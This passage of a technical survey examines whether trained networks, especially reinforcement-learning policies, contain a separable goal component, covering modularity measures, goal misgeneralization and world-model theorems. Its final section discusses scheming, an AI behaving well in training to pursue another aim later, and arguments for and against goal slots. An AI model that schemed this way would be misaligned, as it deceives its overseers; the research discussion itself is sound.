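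The group says the agent learned the simple objective of collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They class this as an instrumental goal, something useful only as a means that the agent has come to pursue for its own sake. They accept that other objectives might also explain its behaviour. For instance, the agent may be pursuing chests without having learned that it can have enough keys. Every key in training opened a chest, so going to any key in sight was always useful. An unnecessary trip also loses little reward, since a 50-step detour reduces the value of a chest by only about 5% at the group's discount rate.

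The most telling detail is that the agent chases keys already in its inventory. An agent that wanted to own keys or open chests would have no reason to do this. The behavior makes more sense as a habit of approaching anything that looks like a key. The agent might instead want keys and mistake the inventory display for part of the maze, but that explanation requires both a goal and a perceptual error. The habit alone explains why the agent chases these keys and why it collects keys it has no use for.

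Even if the agent's choice of what to approach is inflexible, the habit requires flexible navigation, because the agent has to find its way through a maze to each key. The Heist player has a similar habit. Even with no locks in the maze, it usually went to the blue key first, as it had needed to in training, but an offset could send it to the green key instead. A comparable test for the agent in Keys and Chests would be an edit that made it skip the spare keys and still open the chests efficiently.

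## How is modularity in a trained network measured?

The edits to the maze and Heist networks started from a guess about what to look for, such as a channel that tracks the cheese. Another approach is to divide the whole network into parts and then test what each part does. If a policy keeps its target and its navigation in different places, the division might separate them. This approach requires a measure of modularity, and many exist. Sun and Guyon (2023), in *Modularity in Deep Learning*, found no universally accepted definition of modularity, only a shared idea that a modular thing can be divided into smaller parts.

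A network is structurally modular if its units form groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. Researchers can check this from the weights without running the network. Functional modularity concerns what each group does, and researchers usually test for it by removing a group and checking which abilities suffer.

### Cutting a network into groups

The main structural measure comes from graph theory, where a graph is a set of points joined by lines. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) treats each unit of a trained network as a point. A line joins two units in neighbouring layers, and its weight is the absolute value of the network's weight between them, so a strong negative connection counts as much as a strong positive one. In a convolutional network, each channel is a point, and the weight of the line between two channels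 is the sum of the absolute weights in the part of the filter that connects them.

The degree of a unit is the total weight of its lines. The volume of a group $X$, written $\text{vol}(X)$, is the sum of its units' degrees, and $W(X, \bar X)$ is the total weight of the lines from the group to everything outside it. For a division into $k$ groups, the normalized cut is

$$\text{n-cut}(X_1, \dots, X_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar X_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}.$$

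Each term is the share of a group's connection weight that leads outside the group. The total can't exceed $k$, and it is 0 if there are no connections between groups, so a lower total means a more modular network.

Suppose six units form two triangles with lines of weight 1, and one line of weight 0.5 joins the triangles. (Layered networks contain no triangles, but the arithmetic is the same.) The two units at the ends of this bridge have a degree of 2.5 and the other four have a degree of 2, so each triangle has a volume of 6.5. Cutting the bridge gives

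$$\frac{0.5}{6.5} + \frac{0.5}{6.5} = 0.15.$$

Splitting off the two units of one triangle that don't touch the bridge cuts two lines of weight 1. The smaller group has a volume of 4 and the rest has a volume of 9, which gives $2/4 + 2/9 = 0.72$. Splitting off only one of those units is even worse, at $2/2 + 2/11 = 1.18$, because all of that unit's connections lead outside its group.

This penalty on small groups makes a goal component harder to detect. If a single unit stored the destination, as $g$ does in the grid planner, most of its connections would lead to the units that navigate, so the normalized cut would favour grouping it with them.

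All but the smallest networks have too many possible divisions to check, so Filan and colleagues use spectral clustering, an approximate method. It gives each unit $k$ numbers, chosen so that strongly connected units get similar ones, and then groups the units whose numbers are close together. A unit's numbers are its entries in the first $k$ eigenvectors of the matrix $D^{-1}(D - A)$, where $A$ holds the weights of the lines and $D$ holds the degrees. For the two triangles, the first eigenvector gives every unit the same number. The second gives 1, 1 and 0.75 to the units of one triangle and −0.75, −1 and −1 to those of the other, so the signs are enough to separate the triangles at the bridge.

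### Comparing a network with its own shuffled weights

A network with a few large weights and many small ones will have some clusters by chance. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffle the weights within each layer, cluster the shuffled network, and repeat this 50 times or more. If the trained network has a lower normalized cut than the shuffled networks, the difference must come from how its weights are arranged, since shuffling doesn't change their values.

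An early version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), applied this test to image classifiers with four hidden layers of 256 units each. Some of the networks were trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training. After training, the researchers removed 90% of the weights, divided each network into four groups and compared it with 320 shuffled versions.

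| Images | Dropout | Average n-cut, trained | Average n-cut, shuffled | Networks below all 320 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | No | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
| Handwritten digits | Yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 |
| Clothing | No | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| Clothing | Yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 |
| Animals and vehicles | No | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 |
| Animals and vehicles | Yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 |

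Most of the networks were more clusterable than expected by chance, but the differences were small. With four groups, a normalized cut of 2 means that, on average, half of a group's connection weight goes to other groups. The paper calls the trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

The same researchers checked whether training always produces clusters. Networks that trained on random images with random labels, and failed to learn them, were generally no more clusterable than their shuffles. Ten other networks trained on a smaller random set and memorized it, and all ten were more clusterable than all of their shuffles. Clusters therefore seem to form when a network learns something. But memorizing random labels has no obvious sub-tasks, so clusters are weak evidence that a network has divided its task into meaningful parts.

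The 2021 paper extended the test to convolutional networks, the kind used to play CoinRun and Maze. Mid-sized networks trained on the animal and vehicle pictures were typically no more clusterable than their shuffles unless the researchers both used dropout and removed weights. But six large networks trained on ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs, were reliably more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffles.

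Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters arise when different parts of a network compute different things. To test this, they trained networks on images of two narrow digits side by side. For some networks the two digits were always the same, and for others they differed and the right answer was the last digit of their sum. Handling each half separately helps with the second task, and networks trained on it were more clusterable, relative to shuffled versions of themselves, than networks trained on the first. But their normalized cuts were no lower in absolute terms.

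### Removing a group to see what it did

*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021), by many of the same researchers, tests whether the clusters do anything in particular. It splits each cluster by layer and disconnects the resulting groups of neurons one at a time. A group is important if accuracy drops a lot without it. The paper ranks each group's accuracy drop against those of 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer, then combines the rankings into a single number, the Fisher statistic. This number should be about 0.98 if the clusters are no different from random groups, and it rises when unusually many clusters rank near the top.

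For clusters based on the weights of the whole network, the statistic was 2.13 in a digit classifier and 2.54 in a large photograph classifier. It was 1.50 in a network trained on the animal and vehicle pictures, but there the method found only a few crucial clusters among many that hardly mattered. The average cluster in that network scored 0.68 for importance, where 1 means as important as a random group.

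Hod and colleagues also tested for coherence, meaning whether the units in a group share a function. They first checked whether removing a group harmed some classes of image much more than others. Removing a cluster usually caused no more uneven harm than removing a random group, and often less. They then generated an image to excite all of a group's units at once. Clusters generally responded to their images more strongly than random groups did, which suggests that a cluster's units detect related features. They conclude that the clusters tend to perform coherent sub-tasks that don't correspond to classes, but note that their tests can't identify what a sub-task is. In a policy, a group that detects walls could pass both tests as easily as a group that sets the target.

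### Masks that pick out weights

Grouping units may be the wrong approach if several jobs use the same units. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, compare units to wires, which can carry signals for several purposes while the weights do the computing. Their method therefore selects weights. They freeze a trained network and choose a sub-task, such as adding when the network can both add and multiply. They then train a mask that keeps or deletes each weight, with the aim of doing the sub-task well using as few weights as possible. At the start of training, the mask keeps each weight with a probability of 0.9. It can't rescale weights, which limits how far it can turn the network into a different one.

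Csordás and colleagues test whether a network uses different weights for different functions (specialization) and whether it uses the same weights each time it performs the same function (reuse). Their networks usually specialized. For example, when they removed all the weights that a simple feedforward network didn't need for addition, it tended to add even when the input specified multiplication.

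The networks did not reuse the same weights for the same operation. In one experiment, a network received four numbers and had to calculate $a + b$ and $c + d$, each modulo 100. With a mask trained on the first sum, the network scored 100% on that sum and 1% on the second, which is chance. Deleting the weights in that mask left the feedforward network with an accuracy of 20% on the first sum and 94% on the second, so it had learned addition twice, in two nearly separate sets of weights. Csordás and colleagues suggest that sending different inputs to one shared adder is hard to do in a standard network, because the weights that would route the numbers also transform them.

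A policy could have the same problem. If it reaches both the blue key and the green key, it might have learned to navigate twice, once for each, and would then have no single capability component. One could test this by training a mask for each target and comparing the two, but shared weights would be hard to interpret. In these experiments, sharing depended more on whether two tasks used the same inputs and outputs than on whether they needed the same operation. A policy uses the same screen and buttons for every target, so the masks would probably overlap somewhat even if it had learned to navigate twice.

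A mask may also create the function it is supposed to find, since suitable masks can extract well-performing networks even from random weights. Any study that uses masks this way therefore needs to compare trained networks with random ones. Béna and Goodman (2021) did so in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* and found that masks performed substantially better on trained networks.

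### Separate wiring without separate jobs

Béna and Goodman studied how much structural modularity a network needs to produce functional modularity. They built a network from two groups of 100 units, with dense connections inside each group and an adjustable number between them. Each group received its own picture of a handwritten digit. The network had to name one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each group could therefore recognize its own digit and needed to know only whether the other digit was odd or even.

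They measured structure with a score called $Q$, the share of connections that lie inside groups minus the share expected if the connections were rewired at random. If a fraction $p$ of the possible connections between the two groups exists, then

$$Q = \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1-p}{1+p},$$

which runs from 0 for a fully connected network to 0.5 for two separate ones. To measure function, they tested how well each group could identify each digit after a little retraining, which group held the weights that a mask selected for each digit, and how closely each group's activity followed each digit.

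At $Q = 0.35$, which many researchers would call highly modular, the groups showed little or no specialization. Two of the three measures began to rise only when $Q$ passed 0.49, with fewer than 1% of the possible connections in place. The mask measure rose earlier, but not substantially until $Q$ reached about 0.4. The formula helps explain this, because at $Q = 0.35$ it still allows roughly 1,800 connections in each direction, enough to carry far more than one fact about the other digit.

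Their later study, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025), confirmed the result with groups of 25 units. Groups specialized more when units and connections were scarce, and did not specialize when the two digits were strongly correlated. The amount of specialization also changed from one time step to the next as information passed between the groups. So even a clean structural boundary in a policy would not establish that the two sides do different jobs.

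### Similar inputs, different effects

Another method groups units by how they behave instead of how they are connected. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, trained 249 small digit classifiers and used eight measures to calculate how similar each pair of units in a hidden layer was. The "upstream" measures compare what drives the units, for example whether their activations rise and fall together across images. The "downstream" measures compare what the units do, for example whether small changes to them have similar effects on the output. For each measure, an algorithm searched for the grouping with the highest $Q$, calculated from similarities instead of connections.

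The upstream measures grouped units in mostly similar ways, and so did the downstream measures, but the two families produced very different groups in the same layer of the same network. Training reduced this difference only slightly. Much of the similarity among the downstream groupings was already present in untrained networks, so those groupings may partly reflect the random starting weights.

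Lange and colleagues also found that dropout raised $Q$ more than any other training method they tried, although they had expected it to lower $Q$. It did this by making units near-copies of one another, presumably because a copy can fill in when a unit is switched off. They suggest that this may also explain why dropout made the networks of Filan and colleagues more clusterable. If so, the lowest normalized cuts in the table above are partly a sign of redundancy and are weaker evidence of division of labour.

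The disagreement between upstream and downstream groups matters more for a policy, because a goal component's state must both depend on which target the policy has selected and control where the player goes.

### Signals that share their units

Any method that sorts whole units into groups can miss a real division. Suppose a policy has one signal, $t$, for whether the target is to the left (−1) or the right (1), and another, $w$, for whether there is a wall ahead (1) or not (0). Unit A outputs $t + w$ and unit B outputs $t - w$. Both units respond to both signals, so no grouping of the units separates target from wall. But the average of the two outputs is $t$, and half their difference is $w$. Switching off unit A damages both signals, whereas subtracting the average from both units removes $t$ and leaves $w$ intact. Subtracting the cheese vector in the maze network was an edit of this second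 kind, spread across 32,768 activations.

Trained networks often share units in this way. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that single units tend to respond to several unrelated things, and that whole layers aren't natural parts either. A network may represent more features than it has units, which researchers call superposition. This can work if only a few features are active at a time.

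Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, measured how much the choice of parts matters. Their standard is the double dissociation, which neuroscientists use to argue that two abilities depend on different brain regions. Removing one part must impair task A and spare task B, and removing another must do the reverse. They trained a matrix $Q$ (unrelated to the score above) to re-express a layer's activations $h$ as

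$$Qh = [z_A,\ z_B,\ z_{\text{rest}}],$$

so that $z_A$ was enough to perform task A and $z_B$ was enough to perform task B. They then set one part to zero, converted the activations back and tested the network on both tasks. If $Q$ may only reorder the units, each part is a set of whole units. If $Q$ may rotate the activations, a part can be a set of directions that run across many units. The most permissive version also lets the directions meet at other angles.

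The tested networks had learned 11 simple tasks modelled on laboratory experiments. One task was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and another was to report which of two stimuli was stronger. There were two versions of the networks, with different activation functions, the formulas that determine a unit's output. The scores below are higher when removing each part harms performance on its own task and has little effect on the others.

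| How the parts were chosen | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whole units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotated directions | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions at other angles | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Earlier researchers had concluded that the tanh networks were not modular. This was right for modules made of whole units, but the two tasks could be separated once modules were defined by directions that run across units. Saha and colleagues guarded against the possibility that the more flexible method just had more chances to find a good split. They searched for the best assignment of whole units in the tanh networks, which scored only 0.08, and they tested every split on data they had not used to find it. They report similar divisions between content and style in image models and between grammar and meaning in language models. That evidence is weaker because they checked whether each part grouped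 similar examples together, but did not test the effect of removing it.

Failing to find a group of units for the goal is therefore weak evidence that a network has no goal component. A researcher could use Saha and colleagues' method to look for one among directions instead, but would have to name the two functions beforehand and supply examples that separate them.

### Taking the weights apart

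Since 2025, researchers have also tried to split the weights themselves into mechanisms, without naming the functions first. The two-unit example shows what this involves. Suppose the next layer has to double the target signal and pass on the wall signal unchanged, and its two units mix the signals in the same way. Its weights are then

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

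All four weights on the left carry both signals, so a mask that keeps or deletes whole weights can't separate them. But the first matrix on the right transmits only the target signal $t$ and the second transmits only the wall signal $w$, so deleting the first removes $t$ and leaves $w$ unchanged.

Any matrix can be split in endless ways, and the difficulty is finding the split that matches what the network does. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition for this purpose. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits a matrix automatically, but the paper points out that it works on one layer at a time and can't find mechanisms in superposition. The new method instead trains a set of pieces that add up to the original weights, with only a few active on each input. Each piece was as large as the whole network, so the method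 needed a great deal of memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced it with a more practical version. Each of its pieces is a matrix that reads only one direction from a layer's input and writes only one direction to its output, like the two on the right above. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes a related method that looks for pieces in the gradients that individual examples produce.

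*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) presents the most developed version. The pieces must add up to the original weights, each piece must be simple, and as few as possible should be necessary on any one input. Removing any combination of the unnecessary pieces must also leave the output unchanged. This is stricter than removing them all at once. If two pieces cancel each other out, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both count as necessary. To enforce this condition, the training procedure searches for the combination of removals that changes the output most.

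The researchers applied the method to a language model with 67 million parameters, about 19 times as many as the maze network. It produced 9,972 working pieces, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position in a text. Many of the pieces had a recognizable role, and the researchers used them to manually change how the model predicts emotions.

The decomposition is still approximate. Running the model on just the pieces judged necessary raised its prediction error from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The pieces held up fairly well against 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, but after 160 steps the model's output was unrelated to the original model's. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches isn't necessarily desirable. They also noticed that some pieces seemed to do two unrelated jobs.

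Bushnaq and colleagues say that such methods apply readily to any kind of network, which would include a game-playing policy. Whether they would find a goal component may depend on how many targets the policy has, because the methods look for weights that the network uses together on some inputs and not on others. If the policy only ever pursues one target, the weights that fix the target and the weights that steer towards it might all be necessary in every frame, and the methods would then be unlikely to separate them. If the policy has several targets, the navigation weights should be necessary for all of them, while other weights should matter only for the blue key or only for the green one.

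Some researchers change the training so that the parts are easier to separate afterwards. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained small networks on five arithmetic rules, with and without a penalty on the total size of the weights. The penalty pushes many weights to zero. They turned off each weight in turn to find out which rules it affected, then kept only the most influential weights for one rule. In networks trained with the penalty, these subsets performed their own rule nearly as well as the full network and did worse on the others. In networks trained without it, the subsets were larger and performed their own rule less well than the full network.

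Shi and colleagues score a layer by how much its weights' influence is concentrated on single rules. The separation was strongest near the output. A fairly strong penalty raised the deepest hidden layer's score from 0.28 to 0.88, while the first layer still served several rules at once. They also reconnected the extracted parts along a different pathway, without retraining, to reproduce a more complex rule that the full network had learned. This comes close to what we would want from a capability component, which should work with whatever goal it receives.

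Forcing the weights into separate blocks seems less promising. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) describes a trade-off between modular weights and accuracy, and notes that the blocks may not take on meaningful roles. Its method instead makes groups of units compete for inputs, which kept accuracy close to normal and produced groups whose activity followed the image classes.

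### When would a module count as a goal component?

A double dissociation is harder to show between goal and capability than between two tasks. Addition and multiplication can be scored separately, but a player always navigates toward some target. A researcher would have to score which target the player reaches separately from how well it travels, for instance by counting wasted steps and collisions. Damaging the capability component should then make every journey worse without changing the destinations. The edit that stopped the CoinRun network from detecting buzzsaws had roughly this effect. A double dissociation also requires an edit that changes only the destination, which is still missing.

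In Heist, a researcher could supply that half by recording the candidate module's activity while the player heads for the green key and inserting the recording while it heads for the blue one. The player should turn towards the green key and take as direct a route as it does without the edit. The swap should also work in mazes that were not used to find the module, and work much better than swapping random directions or weights of the same size. Removing the module would not be enough, because a player might wander after losing either its goal component or its ability to navigate.

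The module must also not be a record of where things are, which is what channel 55 in the maze network seems to be. There should be mazes where moving the cheese by one cell makes the mouse go to the corner instead of the cheese. In those mazes, a record of the cheese's position would shift by one cell, while a record of the mouse's destination would change from the cheese's position to the corner.

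A module that passed all these tests would be an editable goal variable, even if the normalized cut put it in the same cluster as everything else. To show that the policy also factorizes structurally, a researcher would have to make the same kind of swap with the weights that set the module's state.

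## Are reinforcement-learning policies modular, and when would training separate out a goal?

Most of the networks in these modularity studies classified images or did arithmetic. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) looked for modules in networks that play simple games. The researchers changed the training to make modules form, so we can't infer from their results whether policies trained without that change contain any. Each resulting module controlled movement along one axis, and they report none that held the player's target.

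### A module for each axis

In one game, the player had to reach a particular one of two keys on a four-by-four grid. In the second, it had to reach a goal while avoiding three moving obstacles, and the third added another dimension to the second. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 units each and received the coordinates of objects relative to the player. Soligo and colleagues did not test the CoinRun and maze networks, which have to work from images instead.

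The altered training charged the network for its connections. Soligo and colleagues gave every unit a position on a plane and added a penalty for each weight $w$ that depended on the distance $d$ between the units it joined:

$$\text{cost} = \lambda \sum \ln\left((d - d_s)\,|w| + 1\right).$$

The constant $d_s$ adjusts how much length matters compared with size, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's overall strength. If $d - d_s$ is 1, two weights of size 1 have a total penalty of 1.39 and a single weight of size 2 has a penalty of 1.10, so the penalty favours a few strong connections over many weak ones. The training program also swapped the positions of units when that lowered the penalty. Finally, it removed the smallest weights and trained the network a little longer without the penalty.

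As the penalty increased, the networks began to separate into groups. One group connected the horizontal coordinates to the moves "left" and "right", and another connected the vertical coordinates to "up" and "down". To check what a group did, Soligo and colleagues disabled it by replacing all its weights with −50. In a network for the key game, this reduced up and down moves by 95%. In the obstacle games, disabling a group made the player succeed less often, but a given move was no more likely to end in failure, so the remaining groups evidently still produced sensible moves.

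The form of the input and output probably helped produce this division. The network receives horizontal and vertical positions as separate numbers, and its inputs don't include any walls to go around, so it can work out the two directions almost independently. In a maze, a mouse may have to go left to get further up, so the same division would be much less useful.

The key game comes closest to testing for a goal component because one of the inputs identifies the target key. Both groups used this input however strong the penalty was. Suppose one key is two cells to the right and one cell down, and the other is one cell to the left and two cells up. The horizontal group has to choose between "two right" and "one left", and the vertical group between "one down" and "two up". These choices share only the identity of the key. The network therefore seems to select its target twice, once for each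 axis, much as the arithmetic network learned addition twice. Changing the input should send the player to the other key, but that input was supplied by the designers, not created by training.

Soligo and colleagues also reversed the sign of every weight in a group. In the key game, up and down moves originally ended in success 37 times as often as in failure. Disabling the vertical group reduced that ratio to 9 to 1, and reversing its signs made failures 103 times as common as successes. The reversal changed behaviour greatly but didn't cleanly change the target, because a player with only the vertical group reversed should still approach the correct key horizontally while moving away from it vertically.

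Modularity reduced performance. When modules first appeared, the average return was 11.4% and 12.5% lower in the two obstacle games, but only 0.8% lower in the key game. In Pong, where the player's paddle needs little navigation, the same training produced a single module.

### Modules that a designer builds in

A designer can also build modules into a policy from the start. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Language-Encoded Gated Policy Networks* (Arora, 2025) describes a policy for robot arms made up of several smaller policies and a gate. Each smaller policy receives information about the robot's situation and proposes an action. The gate receives only a written description of the task, such as "close the door", and determines how much each proposal counts towards the final action.

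After 2 million training steps on each of ten tasks, this system succeeded 86% of the time. A single network trained on all the tasks with a standard algorithm succeeded 45% of the time, and separate networks for each task succeeded 93% of the time. Another design, which uses the description to combine different encodings of the robot's situation and passes the result to a single policy, reached 82%. The difference between 86% and 82% was not statistically significant, so splitting up the policy was not clearly better than splitting up the encoding.

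The gate is a goal component in the structural sense, since it has its own weights and a new description can redirect the robot without changing the smaller policies. In one experiment, Arora froze policies that already worked and trained only the gate. But each of those policies had learned its own task, so it contained a small goal as well as a skill. The gate chooses among these policies and can't send the robot to a target that none of them, alone or blended, would reach.

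### Goals that vary and connections that cost

Outside reinforcement learning, two well-known experiments suggest when modules might form without a designer. In *Spontaneous Evolution of Modularity and Network Motifs*, Kashtan and Alon (2005) evolved logic circuits by repeatedly keeping the best ones and changing them at random. The circuits had four inputs, and the goal alternated every 20 generations between two formulas:

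$$(x \text{ XOR } y) \text{ AND } (z \text{ XOR } w), \qquad (x \text{ XOR } y) \text{ OR } (z \text{ XOR } w).$$

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Both formulas need the same two XORs and differ only in how they combine the results. The evolved circuits typically had a part for each XOR and another part that combined them, so a few changes to the combining part were enough when the goal switched. With a constant goal, evolution found circuits that worked but were not modular. Changing the goal at random, without keeping the shared sub-problems, didn't seem to produce modules either.

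In a policy, navigation could be the subproblem shared across goals, as the XORs were in Kashtan and Alon's experiment. If the target alternates between a blue key and a green key in similar mazes, a network that keeps its route-finding and changes only its target should adapt faster than one that has to relearn everything. Ordinary CoinRun and maze training doesn't create this pressure because the reward never changes. The nearest case among the small policies is the player on a four-by-four grid whose target switched between a purple and a blue key every 15 rounds. It learned to switch faster, as Kashtan and Alon's result would predict, but nobody has shown that its network became modular.

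The comparison is limited because the circuits received no signal indicating which formula was in force, so evolution had to rewire them after each switch. This favours a factorization by tuning, in which a small change to the weights changes the goal. A variable that can change the target during play is more likely to be useful when the target varies between or within episodes and the network's inputs indicate which target is current, as in Heist, where the keys left on the screen show which one comes next. Gradient descent also adjusts all the weights together, unlike evolution, so it may depend less on a structure that a few random changes can repair.

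In *The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved modular networks without changing the goal. The networks had to recognize patterns on the left and right sides of a tiny artificial retina. Those selected for both performance and having few connections were much more modular than those selected only for performance, and they often processed the two sides separately.

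Soligo and colleagues' penalty follows the same idea, and their results show why it might not separate a goal from a skill. Penalizing connections favors splitting a network into parts that exchange little information. A network can process the left side of the retina with little information about the right, and in an open grid it can choose horizontal movements with little information about vertical ones. But every navigation decision depends on the target. A separate goal module would need connections to everything that steers the player, and the penalty discourages those connections.

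Sun and Guyon note that editing one sub-task of a trained model requires a task that can be separated into sub-tasks. In ordinary CoinRun, choosing a destination is hardly a sub-task, because the destination is always the same and the network doesn't need to compute it.

Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, argue that the problem is reward itself. An agent trained on reward usually learns how much reward to expect from each situation. That number mixes what the agent wants with how the world works, and it becomes wrong if either changes. They propose replacing it with the probability of reaching a goal $g$ without breaking a constraint:

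$$\kappa_g(x) = \max_a\left[f_g f_c + (1-f_g)\,f_c \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,a)\,\kappa_g(x')\right].$$

Here $f_g$ is the probability that taking action $a$ in situation $x$ achieves the goal, and $f_c$ is the probability that it breaks no constraint. The method also records where and when each policy is likely to finish, so a planner can chain several policies.

The records seem more reusable than a single expected reward. But the formula for $\kappa_g$ also gives the expected undiscounted reward for an agent that earns 1 point for success and nothing otherwise, and it must be solved again for each new goal. Reward and modularity can therefore be compatible. It helps to store what will happen separately from how much it is worth, which is also the aim of successor features.

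### What an agent with many goals must know

Varied goals may encourage a network to keep its skill separate from the goal. The theorem in *General agents contain world models* partly shows what that skill must contain, by using an agent's choices to infer facts about its environment.

Suppose the floor of the five-by-five grid is slippery, so that pressing "right" in a certain cell works only 70% of the time. A researcher gives the player a goal that it can satisfy in either of two ways. It can press "up" first and then succeed in at most $k$ of its next ten attempts to go right from that cell, or press "down" first and then succeed in more than $k$. The player can't make the floor less slippery, so it can only pick the likelier option. When $k$ is 6, the probability of more than six successes is 65%, so a capable player presses "down". When $k$ is 7, the probability of at most seven successes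 is 62%, so it presses "up". From this switch, the researcher can infer that "right" works about 70% of the time.

Repeating this for every cell and move gives a complete model of how the environment responds. If the agent can handle goals with up to $n$ steps, and its chance of success is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible, then the error in each estimated probability $P$ is at most

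$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.5$, $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is about 0.07. With $\delta = 0.9$ and $n = 10{,}001$, it is about 0.02, so even an agent that is only a tenth as likely to succeed as the best possible one must contain an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals.

The paper that proves the theorem also tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The method still recovered a fairly accurate model, and the average error shrank with longer goals at about the rate the formula predicts.

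The original proof assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation. The CoinRun and maze policies don't, because they output probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random and agents that can't see everything. For random agents, the proof requires $\delta$ to be below ½, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two options always gets at least half the best possible chance of success, and so would meet a looser standard without knowing anything. Cifuentes also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough.

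None of this applies to a policy with a single goal. A player trained only to reach the right end of an empty row always presses "right". It would do equally well whether "up" moved it one cell or did nothing, so nobody could learn from its policy what "up" does. We also can't pose the slippery-floor questions to it, because it has no input for them. *General agents contain world models* compares inferring the environment, which requires watching an agent pursue several goals, with inferring rewards from behaviour, which requires watching the agent in several environments.

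Neither one long goal nor many very short ones would be enough. The same paper proves that an agent can be optimal for every goal it must achieve with its next move while its policy contains no information about the probabilities.

The maze network must use information about walls, since it gets through mazes it has never encountered. In a different theorem, Richens and Everitt (2024) show that agents must have learned a model of causes and effects if they adapt well to a sufficiently large set of changes in their environment. The CoinRun agent probably doesn't meet this condition, since it fails when the coin moves, though the theorem sounds more relevant to Procgen, where the levels vary and the reward doesn't.

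The many-goals theorem also doesn't show whether the agent uses its model to plan, or where the network stores that model. Most importantly for factorization, it assumes the agent receives its goal as a separate input. It therefore has implications for the capability component of such an agent, but can't explain how a goal component would arise in a network without that input.

### A goal selected by the surroundings

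A policy without a goal input might still behave as if it had one. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger trained agents in a simple environment where the researchers could specify only some goals explicitly. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and their choices were often hard to explain. The researchers suggest that subtle features of the environment selected the goal, an effect they call implicit goal conditioning.

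In the notation used for policies with a goal input, the suggestion is that

$$\pi(a \mid s) = f(s, h(s)),$$

where $h$ reads the situation and outputs a goal, and $f$ pursues it. The maze network fits this description fairly well, since the position of the cheese seems to act as a signal for which target to pursue.

Like the earlier formula, this one fits any policy unless $h$ is required to be a real stage in the computation, with an output that a researcher could replace. The maze results don't show whether the network has such a stage or only adds up separate pushes towards the cheese and the corner.

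Still, training with implicit goal conditioning might favour a split. Suppose a coloured light in the corner of each maze shows whether the reward is at the cheese or at the top right corner. The network would have to identify the target from the light and then navigate to it. If the mazes varied independently of the light, the same route-finder would be useful for both targets. Ordinary maze training provides no such signal, so any $h$ in the network would be a by-product of which features happened to predict reward.

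### The dispute over goal slots

In 2024, whether networks have a separate place for a goal became part of an argument about AI risk. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, had written a report on scheming, where an AI behaves well in training because it has some other aim to pursue later. He observed that some discussions of scheming seem to assume a "goal-achieving engine" with a separate "goal slot", so that the engine would immediately pursue any new goal put in the slot. The grid planner is this kind of program, with $g$ as its slot.

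One argument for expecting schemers is that far more goals would give an AI a reason to scheme than would make it behave well for the right reasons, so training should be more likely to produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalize. For example, there are 100 million possible sums of two four-digit numbers, if leading zeros count. Nearly all the functions that fit 992 of these sums get others wrong, yet networks trained on 992 sums do learn to add.

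Belrose and Pope reject the principle behind such counting, that every possibility gets the same probability unless there is a reason not to. Some philosophers would still apply it to the most fundamental part of an explanation. A goal in a slot might qualify, because it would come before the behaviour and explain it, so Belrose and Pope also argue against goal slots. Belrose later said this second argument was for readers who still accept some form of the principle.

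Their case against slots has several premises. One is that separation is inefficient. They quote Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, who points out that a fully flexible engine has to keep information that is useless for its current goal and can't take shortcuts that work only for that goal. Another is "goal reductionism", the view that a network learns a collection of habits for different situations, and that people attribute a goal to it afterwards if the goal summarizes those habits well.

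They also argue that an explicit internal objective needn't be the system's goal. For example, a hospital system might generate many plans for an operation, score each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and pick the one with the lowest score. With enough plans to choose from, it might pick one in which the staff clean the room forever and never operate. That plan would get a very low risk score, but it would be odd to describe the system as cleverly trying to avoid lawsuits.

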